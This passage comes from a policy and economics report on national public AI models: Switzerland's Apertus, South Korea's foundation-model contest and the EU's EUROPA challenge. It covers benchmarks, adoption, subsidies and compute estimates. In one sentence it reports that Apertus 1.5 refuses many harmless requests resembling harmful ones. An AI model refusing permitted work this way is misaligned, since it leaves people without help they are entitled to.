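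Version 1.5 is a large improvement, and it has nearly caught up at following instructions. Elsewhere the gap is wide. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so 32 percent is not much better than guessing. Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, and a Swiss model of the same size still trailed it 19 months later, even on questions about Switzerland. An engineer at Artificialy, a company in the canton of Ticino that builds on Apertus, estimated that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it launched, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

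Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, whose team has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that full openness rules out some data and that performance suffers as a result. Openness can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo is also fully open and does better in science, mathematics and programming with fewer than half as many parameters. Retroactive opt-outs and the large share of training devoted to languages other than English may also have lowered Apertus's performance.

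That share helps Apertus in translation. Xu and colleagues compared the small Apertus with Gemma 4 31B on Swiss government texts, in twelve directions between German, French, Italian and English. Gemma, which is nearly four times as large, scored higher in all twelve, but never by more than 0.6 points, with both models scoring around 80. Apertus is well ahead in Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Bilingual judges, who didn't know which model had produced which text, rated its translations from German into Sursilvan, a written form of Romansh, at 77 out of 100. They gave EuroLLM 22B, a European model, 3.5, and a small model from the French company Mistral zero. The judges were the researchers and people they knew, but a gap that large is hard to explain by favoritism. Apertus also beat the same two rivals in Swiss German, but scored only 34 for Bernese and 28 for the St. Gallen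 dialect.

Direct comparisons with closed commercial models are scarce. Xu and colleagues report that the small Apertus model beat Google Translate and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on a collection of especially hard translations. However, it scored only 1.32 percent, or 12 of 911 texts, which is very weak evidence that it translates better than either.

### Who uses it

By September 2026, people and programs had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, from late October, reports six million downloads and says Apertus has overtaken Mistral, but doesn't specify which Mistral models it counted. Neither figure measures use well, because a server that downloads the model every time it restarts is counted each time. A better indication is that Oleg Lavrovsky,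 who leads the project's community work, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derivative models.

The best-documented user is the canton of Ticino, whose officials translate confidential papers between Italian, German, French, Romanian, Ukrainian and other languages. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how Artificialy adapted the small Apertus model for this work using translation data and human corrections. The canton installed it in its own data center, and about 100 employees were the first to test it. In Artificialy's tests, the model scored 90 percent before adaptation and 94 percent after, while Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent without adaptation. Artificialy sells the tool, and it compared an adapted Apertus with an unadapted Llama, but the results do show that a small public model was good enough to build on.

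Swisscom has offered Apertus to business customers since the day the model was released, but Swisscom (2025) gives no customer numbers. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, uses the model to prepare local political news and to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to CSCS (2026). Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it. Proton, a Swiss company known for its encrypted services, lets users of its assistant Lumo choose Apertus 1.5. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that users who volunteer feedback help the researchers improve the model. This feedback is important because commercial developers learn from millions of conversations, while a developer that gives its model away normally sees none of its users' conversations.

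Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable" and complained that it got basic questions wrong. The team's own tests support these complaints, and version 1.5 hasn't fixed the problem. On short factual questions, its small model gives a false answer 72 percent of the time and its large model 60 percent, up from 54 percent in version 1.0. Both are now much better at responding that they have no information about made-up things. Version 1.5 also refuses many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

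Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried Apertus in a service that answers citizens' questions about the city. It found version 1.5 more useful than the first, but still too prone to answers that its sources didn't support, and it hasn't used the model for any client. Artificialy's head of deep learning told Swissinfo that the company is not "doing charity" and often prefers Apertus for translation. Both assessments can be right, because a text to be translated already contains the facts, while a question-answering service has to find them and stick to them.

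### Which companies it competes with

At the release of version 1.5, Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". This seems to be more than an excuse for weak scores, because the universities give the model away under a license that allows commercial use, run no mass-market chatbot of their own, and describe Apertus as a foundation for others to adapt. Given that aim, Apertus hasn't failed just because it has had no visible effect on OpenAI or Anthropic. There is also no sign that it has made them work faster, and a model about two years behind gives them no reason to.

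Apertus's competition with commercial developers is clearest in Ticino, where its rivals are DeepL and Mistral. Cantonal employees may use DeepL, an online translation service, but they have to anonymize documents by hand where data protection rules require it, which puts the commercial product at a disadvantage. Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral used to power Artificialy's translation tool.

The canton had two reasons for the switch. It wanted to keep confidential documents in its own building, which is possible with any open-weight model, including Mixtral. It also wanted to know that the training data was lawful and ethically sourced, which required the data to be public. Gosign's *Apertus* (2026), a German vendor's catalog page, offers the model for work under professional secrecy, such as that of lawyers and doctors, but the contract terms that allow this also cover the other open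 models that Gosign hosts itself. The page distinguishes Apertus from those models by its record of where the training data came from. Apertus's protected market is therefore limited to customers who care about provenance and will accept a weaker model to get it, a much smaller group than everyone who does regulated work.

For everyone else, Apertus is one free model among many, and the large version isn't cheap to run. The Swiss hosting company Infomaniak charges CHF 0.20 per million input tokens and CHF 0.40 per million output tokens for Gemma 4 31B, according to its *Simple and flexible pricing*. ModelCompare, a site that collects prices, lists the large Apertus 1.5 from the same host at $0.87 and $3.10. Safe Swiss Cloud, another host, charges CHF 0.712 and CHF 2.553 for the 70B Apertus. Customers therefore pay several times as much for the large Apertus, even though it scores lower than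 Gemma on every test in the table. Size explains part of the price difference, since the large Apertus has more than twice as many parameters, and low demand may explain some of the rest.

Even a small handicap is probably enough to shut a public model out of this market, because its rivals are open-weight models that any host can offer at a thin margin. The large Apertus model costs more and performs worse than these rivals. It is too far behind to compete in programming, mathematics, factual questions and agentic tasks. Apertus can compete in Romansh, where it is better, and in translation between the other national languages, where the small model nearly matches a much larger one and runs on a customer's own machines. It can also compete where people need the training data itself, as medical researchers and AI Singapore did.

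There is no public evidence that DeepL, Mistral or any other company has changed a price or a contract term because of Apertus, and rivals have little reason to. Apertus can't undercut a host that already sells Gemma for a fraction of Apertus's price, and a hundred testers in one canton are a small loss for DeepL. Mistral may have lost no revenue, because it had published Mixtral's weights.

Crowding out is just as hard to find among companies. Infomaniak, Safe Swiss Cloud, Swisscom, Proton and Artificialy all sell something built on Apertus, so for them it is a free input. Giotto, a Swiss start-up that sells a sovereign AI system to large companies, is now expanding to the general public despite Apertus. Public research is most at risk, because Apertus takes up a significant share of the computing power that Switzerland provides for science. Lavrovsky acknowledges some debate about that.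 Apertus sometimes loses computing time to other projects too. During the training of version 1.5, another project needed the whole of Alps for about two weeks, and Apertus could use it only on nights and weekends.

Private hosts also differ in how quickly they serve the model. In September 2026, Xu and colleagues sent the same requests to the large model through five outside providers, and the average wait ranged from 2.1 to 4.3 seconds. The researchers couldn't tell whether the answers were equally good, because several providers don't offer the kind of access that most of the quality tests need.

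### What a count of sales leaves out

Antoine Bosselut, another of the project's leaders, makes a case for Apertus that doesn't depend on how many people use it today. He told the broadcaster RTS that the makers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight, and that without a model like Apertus the country would have no control over its future in AI. This is a weak argument for the model itself, because anyone in Switzerland can already download Gemma or Qwen, and no foreign government can take back a copy stored in a Swiss data center. But a foreign company can stop publishing new versions. Switzerland would then need people who know how to train a model, and the Apertus project has been giving people that skill.

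At the launch, Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, described Apertus as a means of "strengthening AI expertise across research, society and industry" rather than an ordinary transfer of technology from research to product. The technical report on version 1.5 lists more than a hundred contributors, many of them at the two universities. They have now twice developed a large language model, which few people outside large companies have done.

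The Apertus team learned some things that would be hard to learn from reading. While they were training version 1.5, training speed fell roughly tenfold on 256 of Alps's nodes, but only when a run restarted from a saved copy. CSCS engineers traced the fault to a limit in the network software, and they found it sooner because they had seen a similar problem while training version 1.0. They then published the fix for other Alps users.

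A model of sales omits all of this, and the earlier example with two private firms shows how much that could matter. Suppose the public developer sells nothing, but its published methods help both firms improve their models, so customers value each unit at $7.50 more. Total surplus rises by $486, as much as it did when a public firm with an equally good model entered the market. The price rises from $50 to $53.75 because the product is better, so judging the public project by price alone would wrongly suggest that it had done harm.

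Apertus probably doesn't have an effect of anything like that size. OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly learn much from a model so far behind their own. Small teams that can't afford to train a model from scratch are more likely to benefit, because they can build on the Apertus recipe, data and intermediate versions. A profit-seeking developer has good reason not to publish all this, since doing so gives rivals the recipe and copyright holders a list of what it used. That makes publishing it a natural job for a public firm, though a private nonprofit has done the same with OLMo.

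The argument from expertise could be used to defend any disappointing model, so it needs evidence. The most useful evidence would be where the team members go next. Of the 17 people in the first version's core team, six are in the second version's core team and two more are among its other contributors. The remaining nine are no longer listed as authors. If they now work for Swiss companies and hospitals, the project has done what Schulthess said it would, but if they have joined frontier developers, Swiss taxpayers have been training staff for the companies they hoped to depend on less.

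## South Korea's national model contest

South Korea subsidizes private companies to build its national models and makes them compete for the subsidy, whereas Switzerland gave the job of building a public model to its universities. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025, hoping for models that Koreans could train, change and run without a foreign developer. The ministry set a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. As of December 2026, three companies remain in the contest. None has a model near the target, and the government is about to start another project with roughly ten times the money.

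### Prizes and judging

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The ministry planned to judge the teams about every six months, drop the weakest and give that team's resources to the others, until two remained (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*).

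Teams compete mainly for the resources to train their next model. For the opening round, the ministry rented GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver, equivalent to about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and gave the other three teams use of them. It spent about $45 million on data for all the teams to share, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. Each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data. The ministry offered each team another $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took it. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million. The last two teams are due to have 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027 (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

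A team can earn up to 40 points on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), 35 from outside experts and 25 from people who try the model. It also has to publish its model, so other companies can use the work whether or not the team wins.

### Naver Cloud and the from-scratch rule

The ministry announced the results of the first round in January 2026. LG AI Research scored highest, with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI missed the benchmark threshold. Naver Cloud passed it, but the ministry disqualified the team because its model relied on encoders from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder is a smaller neural network that turns pictures or sound into numbers a language model can process.

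Teams may use open-source tools and copy the design of a foreign model, but they may not use its trained weights. They must start from newly initialized weights and do all the training themselves.

Lee Seong-yeob, a management professor at Korea University, told Digital Today, a technology news site, that a national model must carry no risk of dependence on foreign technology. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University thought the ministry should look at rights instead, because it matters little who trained the parts if a team may change and run its model as it likes. Naver said that it had its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The company had some cause for complaint, because the ministry decided what teams could borrow only after they had submitted their models, according to Kan and colleagues.

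Lee Kyung-jeon seems to be right if the aim is only to keep a model running, since Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already copied under a free license. The from-scratch rule is better suited to testing whether a team could build the next version without help. Naver said it could, but training its own encoder and using it in the model would have been stronger evidence.

No one has measured how much the rule reduces performance. Motif Technologies, the start-up that took the vacant place in February, showed that a team can follow the rule and still build a strong model. Motif has fewer than 30 employees and had raised just $17 million. It trained its model, Motif 3, from scratch with about $15 million of computing, and Kan and colleagues rank it above every other open model from outside China. But that ranking implies that at least one Chinese model is better, and a team free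 to build on that model could have started from a higher level than Motif reached. The contest also lost Naver because of the rule. Naver was one of the few Korean companies that had trained large language models before ChatGPT. It didn't apply for the vacant place, and neither did NC AI or Kakao, a large internet company that hadn't made the original five.

### Why Motif went out

In August 2026 the ministry advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and eliminated Motif. This surprised many people, because Motif 3 had easily outscored the other companies' models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding into one score. The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026) reports scores of 47 for Motif, 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG.

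Two days later the ministry released the best and average scores for each part of the evaluation, which appear in 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*:

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Best team | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | Motif | 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean government benchmarks | 15 | SK Telecom | 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Outside experts | 35 | LG | 29.5 | 28.75 |
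| Start-up executives who tried the models | 15 | SK Telecom | 11.6 | 10.53 |
| Members of the public who tried the models | 10 | LG | 7.6 | 7.03 |

Motif's score of 47 on the index converted to 11.9 points in the contest, so its ten-point lead over Upstage on the index gave it an advantage of only about 2.5 contest points. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user tests. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came last with both users and experts. The users knew whose model they were trying, which may have helped the famous companies. Of the experts' 35 points, 15 were for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute to the industry, criteria on which a company of Motif's size can hardly compete with LG.

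The ministry has a case for giving benchmarks less than half the points, since teams can train for a test. In July an American data company, AfterQuery, approached contestants and offered to raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorization, but it sees only a model's output, not how the team trained it.

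Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that Motif had lost narrowly and mainly on usability. Outsiders can't check this, because the ministry hasn't published each team's total score. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reported that Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry dismissed the objection in September.

### The gap to the frontier and a larger project

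By the ministry's own figures, every contestant was well short of the target of 95 percent of frontier performance. On the same index, Claude Opus scored 63, Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and GPT-5.6 scored 61, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The ministry estimated that reaching the target would take more than 57 points, which was lenient, since 95 percent of 63 is about 60. Motif had 75 percent of the top score, and the three teams that went through have between 49 and 59 percent. Because the ministry dropped Motif, the best model left in the contest is ten points further from the frontier than Motif's.

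Ryu said at the August briefing that the ministry was considering concentrating its support on one developer instead of dividing GPUs among several. It had started to rethink the contest in April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Companies and experts told the ministry that the contest was now too small to keep up. In response, the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate "frontier AI" project. Nam breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. The state would take equity rather than give grants, and private investors would have to match its money.

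Even so, Ryu considers parity with American companies unrealistic. The goal is a model about as good as the best Chinese ones, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. Korea can already download models close to that level, so owning the model and gaining the skills would have to justify spending billions of dollars.

The ministry first considered giving this work to the contest's two winners. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly in October that the ministry chose an open call instead, because handing 10,000 GPUs to companies that had competed for 1,000 would look like favoritism. Lawmaker Park Jeong-ha still worried about a privileged monopoly and pressure on companies to invest. 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* reports Park's figures of 5 trillion won from the state and 11 trillion from private investors. The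 total is about $12 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic raised in November.

On December 2 the Assembly passed a 2027 budget with 4.6 trillion won for the GPUs, data and staff needed to start building a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026). As of October, the ministry had not yet decided which companies would lead the project or whether to set up a new company for it.

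The contest continues alongside the frontier project, and the ministry will choose the final two teams in February 2027. Reports differ on this date because the original plan was for December 2026, and Nam was still saying the end of the year in October, although the extra call that brought in Motif had already delayed the schedule. The ministry confirmed February in a statement on October 2, after a confusing press briefing. The teams will work until the end of January, and the evaluation should finish in mid-February, as Ryu explained in 이 (2026), *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. The winners can then join the frontier project or adapt their own models for particular industries.

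One preview from Anthropic led the Korean government to plan a tenfold increase in spending, but there is no sign that Korea has made American developers work faster. The contest gives teams little reason to spend time on safety. Safety is one of seven fields in the Korean government benchmarks, so if the fields count equally, safety tests are worth about 2 points out of 100.

### What the subsidy buys

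In a column titled 안 (2026), *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것*, the consultant Ahn Kwang-seob argues that dropping any of the teams would have caused an uproar, because the ministry never settled what kind of project this was. Ryu's answers also leave this unclear. The ministry wants the best possible model, but Ryu told reporters that the larger aim was to strengthen the whole Korean AI industry, according to Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* If the goal was to find the best model, the ministry should have kept Motif, but if it was to spread AI through Korean industry, the ministry might reasonably prefer SK Telecom, which already has large commercial services to put its model in.

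The contestants seek profit, so the theory of a welfare-maximizing firm fits the ministry that awards the prizes better than the companies that will sell the models. A grant of GPUs for training lowers a company's fixed cost but not the cost of serving one more customer. In the quantity-setting example, the company would therefore sell the same amount at the same price with or without the grant. The grant changes the market only if it brings in a company that would otherwise have stayed out.

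Such a grant is hard to justify by its effect on total surplus. In the example with two private incumbents, a third private firm needs a grant only if training costs more than $600, and a cost that high exceeds the surplus its entry adds.

Korea can still gain from a new entrant because the incumbents are foreign, so their lost profits are not a loss to Korea. Korean customers gain $550 and the Korean entrant earns $600, so its entry is worth paying for if training costs less than $1,150. These figures assume that the Korean model is as good as its rivals. With a handicap of 25, customers gain $263 and the entrant earns $150, so the limit falls to $413. A country that subsidizes a model far behind the frontier may therefore spend more than it gains, even without counting foreign firms' losses. The duty to publish also limits a winner's earnings, since other hosts can sell its model, but it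 leaves more of the benefit with customers.

A tournament makes sense when a government can't tell in advance which company will do best, and South Korea's couldn't. Motif, which went on to build the strongest model, applied in 2025 but failed to make the original five. If the ministry had picked a single national champion that August, it would have missed Motif. The drawback of a tournament is that several teams duplicate work by each training a complete model from a limited supply of chips.

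The plan to concentrate resources would reduce duplication, but a shortage of chips doesn't explain why the other teams trail Motif. Motif had 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, the same number the government was then providing to each team, and it joined months later. In the current round, each remaining team gets about 1,000 of them, which cost around 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match*. That is twice the cost of all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments. If the ministry gives 10,000 better chips to one group, the outcome will depend heavily on whether it picks the right one, and its record so far isn't encouraging.

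Contestants also work toward whatever the judges measure. In 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that giving the Artificial Analysis index too much weight would put the national budget toward raising scores on a foreign leaderboard. Lee proposed judging usability by verifiable measures, such as response times, the cost of serving the model and results in real workplaces. Customers would also compare these when choosing between a Korean model and an American one, so the ministry would learn more about competition from them than from an impression formed in an afternoon's use.

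### Companies left out, staff and chips

Elimination probably hurt Motif far more than Naver, which has an established business and is building a one-gigawatt data center. Motif had 768 GPUs, exactly the number the government allotted, so they probably came from the government. If so, the company has lost most of its computing power. Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave Korea to find money and chips. Ryu ruled out special help, though Motif can apply to other programs. The ministry says the frontier project will be open to start-ups.

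Losing the contest may also deter customers and investors. Ryu admitted in October that the contest had created a "stigma" for eliminated companies, but called the risk unavoidable. This differs from the crowding out in the economic models, where the state competes with companies. Here, the state's public verdict on one company can lead customers to choose another, even if the verdict is wrong.

An industry official told Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, that the project had enlarged the pool of Korean AI talent, but there are no figures on how many people the teams trained or hired away from other companies. Four of the five original teams turned down money to recruit from abroad, so any growth must have come mostly from within Korea. If Motif leaves, the project would lose some of the people who have done best at meeting its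 goal.

The contest has also used chips that Korea already had. The ministry rented GPUs from SK Telecom and Naver, making two contestants paid suppliers to their rivals. Other customers could not use those chips, although the rent gave both companies a reason to buy more. The frontier project's 10,000 GPUs will be a bigger purchase, but still small compared with the 8.4 gigawatts of data centers that Korean companies intend to build by 2029. Motif's 768 GPUs need less than 2 megawatts, so even if a Vera Rubin GPU uses three times as much power as a B200, 10,000 of them would use about 1 percent of that capacity. Kan and colleagues expect Korea to sell much of the remaining capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

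Small companies and universities could still be short of GPUs in the meantime. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants the ministry to reserve some of its GPUs for them. Ko also warns that the government could take over part of the private market if it builds its own chatbots for the public. Ko would rather it buy Korean companies' services, which would give them a first customer. The ministry's plans are partly in line with this. Under a program called AI for All, it intended to have consortia of companies use domestic models to launch a Korean counterpart to ChatGPT by the end of 2026. This would give the chosen companies customers, but the others would have to compete with a state-backed service.

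The frontier project could also draw users away from the contest's winners. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob says that once a frontier-level Korean model exists, companies and public bodies will probably use it instead of the national foundation models. Bae responds that many industries need something cheaper, faster or more specialized. That is plausible, but those industries can also use free Chinese and American models.

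### Security of supply

Korean officials defend the project mostly on grounds that have little to do with prices. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Within days the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). The order led Anthropic to shut the models down, including for American customers. Some American companies got Mythos back on June 26 (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

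The block lasted less than three weeks, but Egan, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, called it "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). In Korea it made the contest more popular. A ministry official told The Asia Business Daily (*'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls*) that people who had seen no point in a domestic model when they could buy good foreign ones had become more positive. Korean companies now worry that if banks, the armed forces or government offices rely on a foreign model, its owner could stop updating it, raise the price sharply or cut them off.

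The usual calculation of total surplus leaves this out because it assumes that today's sellers will still be selling tomorrow. The quantity-setting example can include it. Suppose two foreign firms supply Korea, and a Korean company has a model with a handicap of 40. In normal times the company sells only 4 units, and Korea gains $126 from having it. If both foreign firms disappear, the company becomes the only seller and charges $80, which leaves Korea $800 better off than with no AI. A public firm with the same model would charge $70 in that emergency and raise the gain to $900, so ownership would matter more than in normal times.

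If it costs $200 a year to keep the Korean model going, the company is worth having only if the chance of a complete cutoff is above 11 percent a year. That seems high, since the June order applied to two models from one company and Koreans could turn to other suppliers in the meantime. While OpenAI and Google were still selling, few people would replace Fable 5 with a model that scores 37 on an index where the leaders score over 60. The chance could be lower if a cutoff would do more damage than lost sales, for example by stopping a hospital or payment system that depends on a model that is cut off.

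Open-weight models weaken the argument further. If American companies stopped serving Korea, Korean hosts could run a Chinese model that is at least as good as anything from the contest. The domestic model would add little unless the Chinese models were also unavailable or Koreans didn't trust them with sensitive work. Kan and colleagues point out that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, already requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement. Moonshot could also stop publishing new versions altogether.

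A Korean model would still leave Korea dependent on the United States, because the frontier project will train it on American chips. Korean chip designers such as FuriosaAI are well behind Nvidia, though the judges credited Upstage for running its model on FuriosaAI's hardware. If Washington restricted chip exports, as it briefly restricted Mythos, Korea could keep running its existing models on the GPUs already in its data centers, but it would struggle to train better ones.

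## The European Union's Frontier AI Grand Challenge

Like South Korea, the European Union held a contest to decide who would build its model, but the EU's contest had a single round and a single winner. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on February 13, 2026. On June 19 it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn. The consortium gets time on public supercomputers and has to give its model away. Domyn plans to release the model in 2027. It will have a strong European rival, because the French company Mistral published the weights of a larger model in October 2026.

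### What the Commission asked for

The winner has to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The Commission's launch announcement, *Turning strategy into action* (2026), set the more ambitious goal of outperforming the state of the art on a range of relevant tasks.

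*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026), from Cineca, the Italian consortium that runs one of the supercomputers, gives the entry rules. Applicants had to be under EU control and to have built models with more than 100 billion parameters. Universities could take part, but a private company had to lead. The winner must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and publish the model's weights and architecture. Cineca doesn't mention the training data, so EUROPA may be only open-weight, whereas Apertus is fully open.

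The size requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. The Commission encouraged a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Training cost depends mainly on the number of parameters used for each token, so a developer can raise the total without paying much more. Mistral, a European company, had passed the size threshold before the contest opened. Its Large 3 model, from December 2025, had 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion were active at a time.

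### Domyn and its partners

Uljan Sharka founded Domyn in 2016 as iGenius and still runs it. *Milan's Domyn raises over $1bn Europe's largest AI round, mostly in debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its customers as banks, insurers, drug companies, defense contractors and governments. Domyn pitches them on owning a model instead of renting access to someone else's. The company has experience at roughly the right scale, since its earlier models include ones with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. But it compared its larger commercial system with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

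Its partners are two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's applied research organization. They led the project that built Teuken-7B, a small model trained from scratch on all 24 official EU languages (Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source*). The consortium therefore includes people who have trained large models and people who have worked in all the required languages, but apparently no one who has trained a large model in all of them.

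In August, Domyn raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90 percent of it debt, to expand Colosseum, a supercomputer in southern Italy with nearly 6,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Stanciuc reports that Domyn wants €1 billion in annual revenue within three years, up from tens of millions. With that much debt, Domyn needs paying customers soon, which could make it reluctant to give away its best work.

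Under the categories used earlier, EUROPA is closer to a subsidized private champion than to a public firm. The state owns no part of the model, and the public gets its return through the duty to publish. The project also has foreign suppliers. Colosseum runs on American chips, Microsoft distributes Domyn's models, and Domyn (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as a partner in its supercomputer.

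The latest plan is for a model with about 500 billion parameters, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports from late October. Domyn has meanwhile released Domyn Edge, a smaller model with 4 billion parameters. It trained Edge on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo, the machine Cineca runs.

### How much computing the prize provides

The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC is the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers. To compare the prize with a training run, we must convert that percentage into floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

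1. EuroHPC has bought twelve supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers*. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. The other machines already running add perhaps the equivalent of 16,000 more, which makes 40,000.
2. The winner's 2.5 percent is then 1,000 chips. Over a year they supply 8.76 million GPU hours.
3. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 1,000 chips could perform 3.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed.
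4. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other. If they reach 40 percent of full speed, the prize comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

EuroHPC advertises JUPITER's speed as one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, but that figure is for the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulations. Using it to estimate the prize's computing power would give an underestimate by a factor of more than 20.

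The total of 40,000 chips is the weakest part of the estimate. EuroHPC shares time on its machines with the countries that host them, and if the 2.5 percent applies only to EuroHPC's own share, the prize could be half as large. New machines would increase the prize. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts Alice Recoque, a second exascale system, among its twelve systems, and in August EuroHPC ordered a €388 million machine for Finland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). A reasonable range is 0.6 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

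The best figure for frontier models comes from Anthropic. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) gives this figure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post. A commenter there guesses that Claude Fable 5 used about three times as much.

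| Training run | Computation, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| EUROPA's prize, estimated | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large 4, estimated | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Up to 10²⁶ |
| Claude Fable 5, a commenter's guess | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The estimate for Mistral uses the same method. *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 Blackwell chips, each roughly 2.5 times as fast as a JUPITER chip.

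EUROPA's computing prize is thus about an eighth of the ceiling for most Claude models and perhaps a twenty-fourth of what Fable 5 used. This gap is much smaller than the gap in money. But the Claude figures cover only finished models, and developers also use a great deal of computing on unsuccessful experiments. EUROPA would have to fit its experiments into the prize or run them elsewhere.

The prize should still be enough to train the planned model. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token. If EUROPA activates 5 percent of its 500 billion parameters, about the same share as Large 4, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the prize. If all 500 billion were active, it would take more than three times the prize. The Commission's 400-billion-parameter threshold is therefore a very weak indicator of how capable the model will be.

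At $2 per GPU hour, the prize is worth about $18 million. Switzerland, with about one-fiftieth of the EU's population, gave the Swiss AI Initiative slightly more GPU hours for Apertus and its other research. Domyn could do as much computing as the prize provides in less than four weeks on Colosseum if the whole machine were available. The Commission's endorsement may well be worth more to Domyn than the computing, especially when Domyn is selling to governments.

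None of this pays for inference. According to Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026), Sharka told an EU commissioner that serving hundreds of millions of people would take massive new infrastructure, and proposed spreading the work across the 27 member states. Until someone funds that infrastructure, EUROPA will depend on commercial hosts, as Apertus does.

### Two other European designs

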